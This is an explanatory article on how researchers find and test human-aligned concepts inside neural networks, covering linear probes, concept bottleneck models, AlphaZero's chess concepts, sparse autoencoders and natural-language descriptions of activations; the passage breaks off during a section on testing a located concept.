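# Human-aligned concepts and abstractions in AI systems

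## Concepts, abstractions and representations

A concept in an AI system is human-aligned to the extent that it groups cases as people's own concept does, closely enough for people to recognise it and work with it. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers specify how those numbers change during training, but not what the network should pick out in its inputs. A network that learns to label photographs of hangars and airfields may develop a unit that responds to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was never one of its labels. How closely that unit matches what a person means by "aeroplane" depends partly on how the network works and partly on what a concept is, which philosophers and psychologists were debating long before neural networks existed.

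### From an input to a point in a space

A network receives its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each of the many units in its first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The outputs form a new list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input, and so on until the last layer produces an answer. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, work similarly but add each layer's output to a running list instead of replacing the list.

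The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 4,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distance and direction still have exact meanings in it, so researchers can ask which inputs lie close together and what changes between points.

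In the simplest case, a concept has a unit to itself, and some units do behave this way. Others respond strongly to things that people see as unrelated. Tim Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. A concept can also be spread across several units, with no single unit tracking it. Suppose a layer has two units, and the sum of their values is the amount of some concept in an input. An input at (3, 3) has 6 of it. Inputs at (5, −5) and (−5, 5) have none, yet the first unit is highest on (5, −5) and the second is highest on (−5, 5). Anyone who inspected the units one at a time would miss the concept, which lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1).

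Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of a network's representations. If $h(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, the amount of the concept in $x$ is roughly $\phi^\top h(x)$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding some of $\phi$ to the representation should also shift the network's output towards the concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. The step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender.

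Representing concepts as directions would also explain why one unit responds to both cats and cars. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but many more at nearly right angles, so a network could store far more concepts than it has units if it can tolerate a little interference between them. Researchers call this superposition, and it would mean that each unit helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because units with mixed responses can arise even when a network has enough units to give each concept its own.

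The strong version of the linear hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of support and is nearly impossible to refute. Even success on analogies like the king-and-queen example varies with the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same. Researchers mostly still assume that concepts are directions because directions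 are easy to find and manipulate. Probes and sparse autoencoders, the usual tools for locating concepts, rely on that assumption and can miss a concept with some other shape.

### What counts as a concept

This geometry does not settle what a concept is. "Bird" is a fair test of the main accounts. A good account should count robins and penguins as birds, but not bats, and ideally explain why a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin.

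On the classical account, a concept is a rule that lists conditions every member meets and nothing else does. "Winged animal that flies" fails as a rule for "bird" because it admits bats and excludes penguins. "Animal with feathers" classifies both correctly, but it makes a penguin as much a bird as a robin, so it doesn't explain why people judge typical members of a category faster than atypical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) raises this objection and also objects that such rules have proved hard to find. Philosophers have spent decades looking for the rule behind "knowledge", for example, and still do not agree on one.

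The psychologist Eleanor Rosch started with typicality in *Principles of Categorization*. People agree closely about which members of a category are good examples, even when they disagree about where the category ends. English can mark how typical a member is. A penguin is "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say that of a robin. Rosch traced typicality to the way attributes cluster in the world as people perceive it, where wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. The most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories. Later theorists turned this finding into the prototype account, on which something is a bird if it has enough of the usual attributes. If those attributes are wings, flight, feathers, a beak and laying eggs, a robin has five, a penguin four and a bat two. A threshold of three therefore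 includes the robin and the penguin but excludes the bat, and the count ranks the robin as the more typical bird.

When people stop to think, they don't classify animals by appearance alone. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. They would presumably also say that a bat in a convincing feather suit is still a bat. Cases like these led some psychologists to argue that a concept works more like a term in a small theory, in this case a theory about what animals are like inside and who their parents were.

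*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes that people store the examples they have met and classify each new case by comparing it with them, without using rules or averages. In this model, the similarity of two items is a product, with one factor between 0 and 1 for each attribute on which they differ. The probability that someone answers "bird" is the new case's total similarity to the stored birds divided by its total similarity to all stored examples.

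Suppose a learner remembers one robin (which has feathers and a beak, and flies) and one mouse (which has none of these attributes), and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A penguin differs from the robin on one attribute and from the mouse on two, so the robin's share of the total similarity is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 0.83. If the same learner instead attends almost entirely to flight, a mismatch in flight might multiply similarity by 0.01, and a mismatch in feathers or beak by 0.9.

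| New animal | "Bird" score, equal attention | "Bird" score, attention on flight |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Penguin | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Bat | 0.17 | 0.99 |

The numbers are invented, but the behaviour follows from the formula. The first column reproduces typicality without a rule or a prototype. The second column uses the same two stored examples but gets the penguin and the bat backwards. Two learners can therefore share all their examples and agree perfectly on robins, yet still have different concepts.

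This matters for networks because many of them learn from labelled examples. Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the set of cases to which it applies, from its meaning, which includes what follows from belonging to it. Räz points out that training labels supply only part of an extension, and that researchers who look for a concept inside a network usually specify it by examples too. For example, pictures of robins, penguins and bats cannot separate "has feathers" from "has a beak", because each animal has either both or neither. Adding a picture of a squid, which has a beak but no feathers, could separate them.

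In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They needed a definition that would also cover concepts nobody had named yet, so they defined a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. They test a candidate concept by transfer, teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent gets better at the task. Their example is "beak". A pupil who has grasped it can use it to identify birds, including penguins but not bats.

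The definition doesn't specify how the knowledge is stored, so it applies to both brains and neural networks. It also makes what counts as a concept depend on the task. Someone choosing netting to keep flying animals out of an attic needs a concept that includes robins and bats but excludes penguins, and under this definition that concept is no worse than "bird". Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have any natural description in human terms. Both definitions treat a concept as a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases and supports inference or action, which is enough common ground for comparing people with machines.

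### Abstraction as selective loss of detail

An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters for some range of uses and discards the rest. Calling an animal a bird, for example, leaves out its colour, its weight and which branch it is on. According to an estimate in Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho's *Categorization and Concepts*, people can tell apart at least 10,000 colours, but they have far fewer colour concepts. Grouping things under a concept saves a lot of memory and greatly improves prediction, because what someone learns about one member of the group can carry over to the others.

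Which details an abstraction can leave out depends on its use. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food but relevant to one that wants to climb out. An abstraction can also discard too little or too much detail. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, imagine a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, which would be too specific to use twice. The word "thing" discards too much, since it applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. Most words that stay in use fall between these extremes.

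In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) uses "abstraction" to mean extending a concept to new situations, as when people speak of the bridge of a song or of bridging the gender gap. This more active sense fits with abstraction as leaving out detail, because the concept of a bridge without the steel and the river is roughly a link across a gap, which a song can also have.

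### Present, recognisable, usable, adopted

Saying that a network "has" a human concept, or that people "understand" one of the network's concepts, can mean several things. The concept may be present in the network. People may be able to recognise it, or to use it. They may also adopt it, meaning they keep using it and passing it on after the machine that supplied it is gone.

Even whether a concept is present in a network depends on what counts as presence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a study of how several fields talk about representation, distinguishes the information that an internal state carries from whether that information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signals that leave the eye carry information about which object is in view, but they need much more processing before the object can be read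 off simply. If carrying information were enough, the raw pixels of a photograph would already contain the concept "bird". A stricter standard, close to the one Barez and colleagues set for a feature, is that some structure in the representation predicts the concept and that changing the structure changes what the network does.

People can fail to recognise a concept that is present in a network. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the board relative to whose turn it was. Simple linear probes for black and white discs therefore reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% in one of the middle layers. From the first result alone, one could easily have concluded that the network kept no plain record of the board.

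People can understand a concept and recognize examples of it without being able to use it. Anyone who plays chess can understand the statement that AlphaZero readily gives up material for a better position, and can spot the habit in its games. Hewitt and colleagues give this as an example of a description that is too high-level. It does not specify which sacrifices are sound, so it would not help a player much, and it provides too little information for controlling or trusting the program.

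People also use concepts that they never adopt. Goldstone and colleagues discuss categories that people put together for an occasion, such as things to take out of a burning house, which groups children with jewellery. Such a category is extremely useful, but only for a few minutes. People may likewise use machine concepts without adopting them. Four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its concepts, which is evidence of use. Adoption would mean playing those ideas in their own games and teaching them to others. Chess players have adopted "fork" and "pin" in this way, having worked them out together over many games and much discussion, and now hardly notice that they are using them.

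### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, who co-wrote both the AlphaZero study and the paper by Hewitt and colleagues, draws human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, $H$ and $M$. The overlap, $H \cap M$, contains the shared concepts, while $H - M$ contains the human-only concepts and $M - H$ the machine-only ones.

King safety in chess is plausibly a concept that humans and machines share, since researchers have found correlates of it inside chess programs. The standard candidate for a concept that only machines have comes from the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Lee and the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that some general pattern lay behind it, and wrote in 2025 that people did not yet understand what that pattern was.

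It is harder to show that a concept is human-only than the drawing suggests, because the evidence is always a failure to find the concept in a model. In two language models, for example, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital, but not of the relation between a company and its chief executive. This is not enough to call the second relation human-only, because the models may represent it in a form the researchers didn't look for, as happened in the Othello case.

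People and machines may share a concept only partly. Hewitt and colleagues expect that nearly every apparently shared concept would turn out to differ between the two when examined closely. Their example is a single unit that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label was reasonable, but people may assume from it that the unit classifies sarcastic text, for example, as they would, and the label gives them no reason to think so. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the machine's version a separate name, $\text{sentiment}_M$, until someone has worked out how it differs.

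The size and precision of the overlap between human and machine concepts limit what people can do with a system. Anyone who checks a network only for familiar concepts can miss a decision based on a concept that only the machine has. Similarly, a person who tells a system to avoid harming birds relies on it applying "bird" to the same animals they would, including in cases that neither has met. If the system's nearest concept is closer to "flier", it will appear to follow the instruction around robins but may harm flightless birds. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat understanding and controlling AI as one problem of communication, in which people need words for the machine's concepts as well as ways to convey their own. Most research so far has focused on concepts that people readily understand, and Barez and colleagues describe those that matter to a network's computation but fit no human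 category as underexplored.

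## How concepts are located inside a network

Researchers look for concepts inside a network in two ways. They can start from a concept that people already have, such as stripes or a threatened queen, and search the network's representations for it. This method finds only concepts that people already know. Researchers can also use a procedure that breaks the representations into parts without a list of concepts, then work out what each part stands for. The procedure can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce parts with no clear meaning, or different parts each time it runs.

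### Fitting a direction to examples

Researchers usually locate a known concept with a linear probe. They gather inputs that show the concept and inputs that don't, run them through the network and record the representations at one layer. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to distinguish the two groups using a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, without changing the network. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could learn the concept from almost any representation, so they would learn little about the network from its success.

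Suppose a layer has two units. Four pictures of striped objects produce the representations (5, 5), (7, 5), (6, 4) and (6, 6), which average (6, 5). Four random pictures produce (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), which average (2, 2). Since both groups spread evenly around their averages, a standard linear classifier draws its boundary halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. That line is a step of (4, 3), which has length 5, so the concept direction, scaled to length 1, is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The halfway point (4, 3.5) comes to 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 5.3, and the score of a new representation $h$ is

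$$s(h) = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2 - 5.3.$$

A new picture at (4, 5) scores 0.9, so the probe classes it as striped. A picture at (5, 1) scores −0.7 and is classed as not striped, even though its value on the first unit is higher.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named such a direction a concept activation vector and used it to ask a further question: would a little more stripiness make the network more confident that it is looking at a zebra? Let $g_{\text{zebra}}(h)$ be the zebra score that the later layers compute from $h$. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is its rate of change along the concept direction,

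$$S = \nabla g_{\text{zebra}}(h) \cdot v.$$

If, for one zebra photograph, the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first unit and falls at a rate of 1 with the second, then $S$ = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Moving the representation by 0.1 along $v$ would raise the score by about 0.1. For another photograph the rates might be 0.5 and −1, which gives $S$ = −0.2, so the same move would lower the score. Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class by the fraction of its photographs with positive sensitivity. If three out of four zebra photographs had positive sensitivity, the fraction would be 0.75. This fraction depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a barely positive one counts as much as a large one.

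With this method, anyone can supply a concept after training, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. But any set of pictures yields a direction, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Concepts that passed this test include stripes for the zebra class and red for the fire engine class.

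A direction that passes can still contain more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, the top three were all pinstripes. The direction had presumably picked up suits and ties. Its name came from the person who chose the photographs, not from the network.

Another approach tests units one at a time instead of fitting a direction. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) treated each unit of a language model as a classifier for a concept such as "cat", using sentences about cats and sentences about other things. They called the units that did well enough "expert neurons". In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, different samples of sentences about a concept produced sets of experts that overlapped by about 80%. The sets also partly reflected how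 concepts belong to broader categories. In the largest model they studied, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9% for mismatched concepts.

### Making a network predict through named concepts

Probes take a network as they find it. Koh and colleagues proposed building the concepts in from the start, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network, $g$, turns an X-ray into a short list of concept values, such as whether there are bone spurs. Another part, $f$, predicts the severity of arthritis from that list alone, so the whole prediction is $f(g(x))$. Training needs the right answer $y$ and the right concept labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ for each image, and the loss has a term for each kind of mistake:

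$$L = L_{\text{target}}\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Engineers can also train the two parts separately, with $f$ learning either from the true concept labels or from the values that $g$ predicts. Networks trained in any of these three ways made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Joint training lets the network adjust its version of each concept to improve the final prediction, so the concept can drift from the one that people labelled.

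Users can correct the network at an intermediate step, an advantage that *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) treats as central to the design. If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can change the entry for it from 0 to 1 and rerun $f$.

This works as intended only if the entry means "bone spur" and nothing else. Many bottleneck models pass on a degree of confidence, such as 0.83, and the exact value can carry information unrelated to bone spurs, a problem called concept leakage. The remedies listed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) include training the two parts separately and passing on only a 0 or 1. An early critique, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), traced concept predictions back to the parts of the image that drove them and found nothing that matched the concepts' names, so a network can evidently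 get the labels right from the wrong evidence.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

By the early 2020s researchers had found many human concepts inside networks, but mostly in networks trained on human writing or human labels, so the concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero allowed a cleaner test because it had reached a superhuman level at chess without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed it for the concepts that human players use.

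The researchers took concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, computed the concepts for every position and recorded AlphaZero's representations of the same positions. They trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions and tested it on new ones. Repeating this at each of the network's 20 layers, and for snapshots taken over a million training steps, let them map when and where each concept became readable.

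They scored numerical concepts by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board, to the untrained network and to random labels. These comparisons matter because the raw board already contains all the information about a position, and the network can only make that information easier to extract.

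Probes could barely read many concepts until about 32,000 training steps, after which their scores improved quickly. In a trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off around the tenth. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report the results for each concept in a longer, earlier version of the study. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hard to predict before 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps onwards a probe at the tenth layer reached an $r^2$ above 0.75. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move kept getting easier to read from layer to layer, so the network did some lookahead even without its separate search program. A second training run produced much the same patterns across layers and training steps.

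The concepts also became important in a recognisable order. Early in training, material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, and king safety and mobility mattered only later. The team, quoted in The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, describe a similar order in how it learned openings: first the values of the pieces, then a burst of basic opening knowledge, then hundreds of thousands of steps of refinement.

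Some concepts did not fit this pattern. Stockfish's scores for threats and material balance were most readable in the early layers and then faded, perhaps because AlphaZero used them only as intermediate steps. Probing only the last layer would have missed them. Several concepts about pawns were unreadable in every layer. The probes may have failed to detect them because the team penalised probes for using many numbers at once, and pawns occupy many squares.

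In 12 of the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The error was largest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search plays the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate the position as it stands. McGrath and colleagues therefore interpret the errors as a difference in how the two programs evaluate positions.

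The study is still good evidence that a network can learn something close to human concepts without human examples. It is harder to say how close, because a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that correlates with it, or show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

### Letting the method propose the concepts

Chess players had already written down much of what they know, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model might represent. Sparse autoencoders are a way to search without one. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes a representation $h$ from the network under study, rewrites it as a long list $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from the few that are left:

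$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the representation space, and together these columns form the dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. In its classic form the training loss is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j z_j,$$

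where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the dictionary for the two-unit layer contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The representation (4, 3) can be written without error as 4 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, for a total activation of 7. It can also be written without error as 5 times (0.8, 0.6), for a total activation of 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, which favours using the single diagonal feature. If stripes in the data often produce representations along that diagonal, the penalty encourages the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them, even without labels for stripes.

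The penalty also makes all activations come out a little small, because an activation of 4.95 gives a slightly lower training loss than the correct 5. Many current autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input, a variant known as TopK.

Neither version rewards features for being understandable to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that someone has to name them afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. To grade the label, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. OpenAI researchers first automated this procedure in 2023, for single units in GPT-2, and others soon applied it to autoencoder features.

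Grading labels catches bad ones, but it cannot distinguish a feature for hospitals from a feature for a writing style common in texts about hospitals unless the test includes texts that have one without the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have obtained plausible labels even for autoencoders trained on language models whose weights were random. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

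### Whether the same features come back

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same representations can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared in one large dictionary. If autoencoders uncovered the units in which a network works, the two should find roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the space of representations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

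Later studies have mostly found more agreement, though how much depends heavily on the set-up. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m, a small model. Both teams count a feature as recurring if another run has a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

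| Study | Model | Dictionary size | How often features recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared between runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance of recurring in another run |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64%, 56% and 3% recur in every run, with 64, 128 and 256 active features |

The figures come from different models and measure slightly different things, so they don't show that autoencoders improved. The sharp drop in the last row comes from one study of one model, in which only the number of active features changed. With 256 active features, most of the dictionary had almost stopped activating, but even among the features still in use, only about 16% were stable.

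The 75% average combines two main groups of features. In the GPT-2 experiment, most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, whose labels more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad topics.

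Taken together, however, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the region differently, much as two surveyors might lay grids at different angles over one field. On this account, the region contains something real, but no single feature in it deserves its own name.

Training many autoencoders to find out which features to trust takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from one run, using six easily computed statistics that ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its neighbours in the dictionary. Features closer to their neighbours tended to be more stable, although the team had expected isolated features to be more reliable.

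The concepts a researcher finds also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger dictionaries may add features that smaller ones missed, but may also learn narrower, combined concepts because these make the description sparser. A small dictionary might describe a picture with "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for blue squares. Both descriptions are correct, so which concept a researcher sees depends on the sparsity penalty rather than the network.

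Some of the inconsistency comes from the training method and looks fixable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made artificial representations from a known dictionary, so that they could check how well autoencoders recovered it. A TopK autoencoder recovered a dictionary of about 3,000 directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but the similarity fell to 0.18 with about 12,000 directions. Recovery also got worse when a few features were common and most were rare, as is probably true of concepts in ordinary text.

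Choi and colleagues' method replaces the encoder, which estimates all the activations in one pass, with a small optimisation problem solved for each input. It recovered the dictionary nearly perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, where the true dictionary is unknown, it made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six standard autoencoders. In the artificial tests, methods that gave more consistent results across runs also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionaries. This gives Choi and colleagues some grounds for treating consistency as a sign of accuracy, although several runs could in principle produce the same mistake.

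### Autoencoders against simple probes

An unstable dictionary could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They expected the features to help most when there were few examples, one class was much more common than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test inputs were unlike the training ones.

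To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding that option slightly lowered average performance. Adding it didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or imbalanced either. The researchers also compared the probes directly on data with wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs, and plain logistic regression did better overall. The autoencoder features helped them notice faults in some datasets, but simpler methods then found the same faults.

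*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. Good probing results therefore don't show that training found meaningful directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes sparse features in vision models that beat a probe on the raw representation at classifying images, but not at outlining objects or estimating depth.

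A probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for. The reason to use an autoencoder is that it doesn't need labelled examples, so it can be used to look for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A dictionary feature still needs a name, and some researchers now try to get a description directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer questions about another model's representations. The researcher inserts the representations into the oracle's prompt, in place of certain words, and adds a question. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the point in the text where the representations were recorded. An oracle can answer fluently without good grounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*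 (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its internal states.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, removed the need for known answers. One copy of the model turns a representation into a few short paragraphs of English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the representation from the text alone. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but the representation passes through English instead of a dictionary. On three Claude models, the rebuilt representations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

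After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", a description of the model's internal state mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into representations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about half of the attempts.

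Many details in the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about particulars, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes rather than single statements, and check important findings with other methods.

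Šekrst and Geld object to the standard of success because a description can pick out the right representation while being wrong about what that representation does, just as "the man in the red hat" can pick out the right person even if the hat is orange. For example, the system's describing model often labels a state as a model's "belief" that it is being tested. That state does differ between tests and real use, but Šekrst and Geld note that it could be tracking artificial wording or the format of a benchmark.

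### Language models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs has returned to the bottleneck idea at a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes and autoencoders struggle because they look for meaningful parts in models that were not trained to have any. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, with a list of concepts from the start.

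First they needed the list. Their software drew hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The concepts range from broad ones such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and include matters of style such as sarcasm. In the finished model, the score $\ell_y$ of each possible next token $y$ is a plain sum:

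$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that belongs to no concept. Suppose the word "goal" scores 3.0, with 2.1 from football, 0.4 from news reporting and 0.5 from the residual. Switching off football at that last step leaves exactly 0.9. A probe offers no such guarantee, because the direction it finds may play no part in the model's output.

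Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a series of smaller models, adding the concepts reduced performance by a roughly constant amount as computation grew a thousandfold, while the models became better at predicting the labelled concepts and relied less on the residual. This is evidence against the common assumption that readable models must fall further behind as they grow, at least up to this size.

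A fixed list also avoids the problem of features changing from run to run, since every model trained this way has the same named concepts. But the names can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but the label would mislead people about the reason for it. And because the list comes from tags on existing documents, it has no entry for a concept that people have never named. If the model learned one, it would have to represent it in the residual or within a concept with another name.

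## Testing whether a located concept matches the human one

Researchers can label a probe or a dictionary feature "dog", but the label is only a hypothesis. Some tests of it rule out much more than others. From weakest to strongest, researchers test whether they can read the concept from the network better than from a control, whether changing it changes the network's behaviour as the concept predicts, whether it covers the same cases as the human concept, whether it relates to other concepts in the same way, and whether knowing about it helps a person predict the system.

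We can apply all five to an invented example. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to the look of a dog and one that responds to leashes. Researchers collect photographs of dogs, most of them on leashes, and find a feature along the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which they name "dog".

| Photograph | First unit (dogs) | Second unit (leashes) | "Dog" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
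| Dog without a leash | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Leash on a hook | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

### Reading the concept better than a control

Any cutoff between 0 and 3.2 on the feature separates photographs of dogs from photographs of empty streets, and a researcher might choose the midpoint, 1.6. The feature should also beat the usual controls, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained network. These controls rule out luck and an overly powerful probe, but they don't test whether the feature also responds to leashes. A leash without a dog scores 1.8, so it would be classified as a dog, and researchers won't discover this unless they show the network such an image.

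Räz connects this kind of problem to an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine about what words refer to. Where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the same patch of the image. Methods that pick the best match from a fixed list of concepts can also fail because the right concept may not be on the list. Räz proposes looking for the same concept with several independent methods, and testing the methods on synthetic images in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts too. A few pictures of dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs would be enough to test the "dog" feature.

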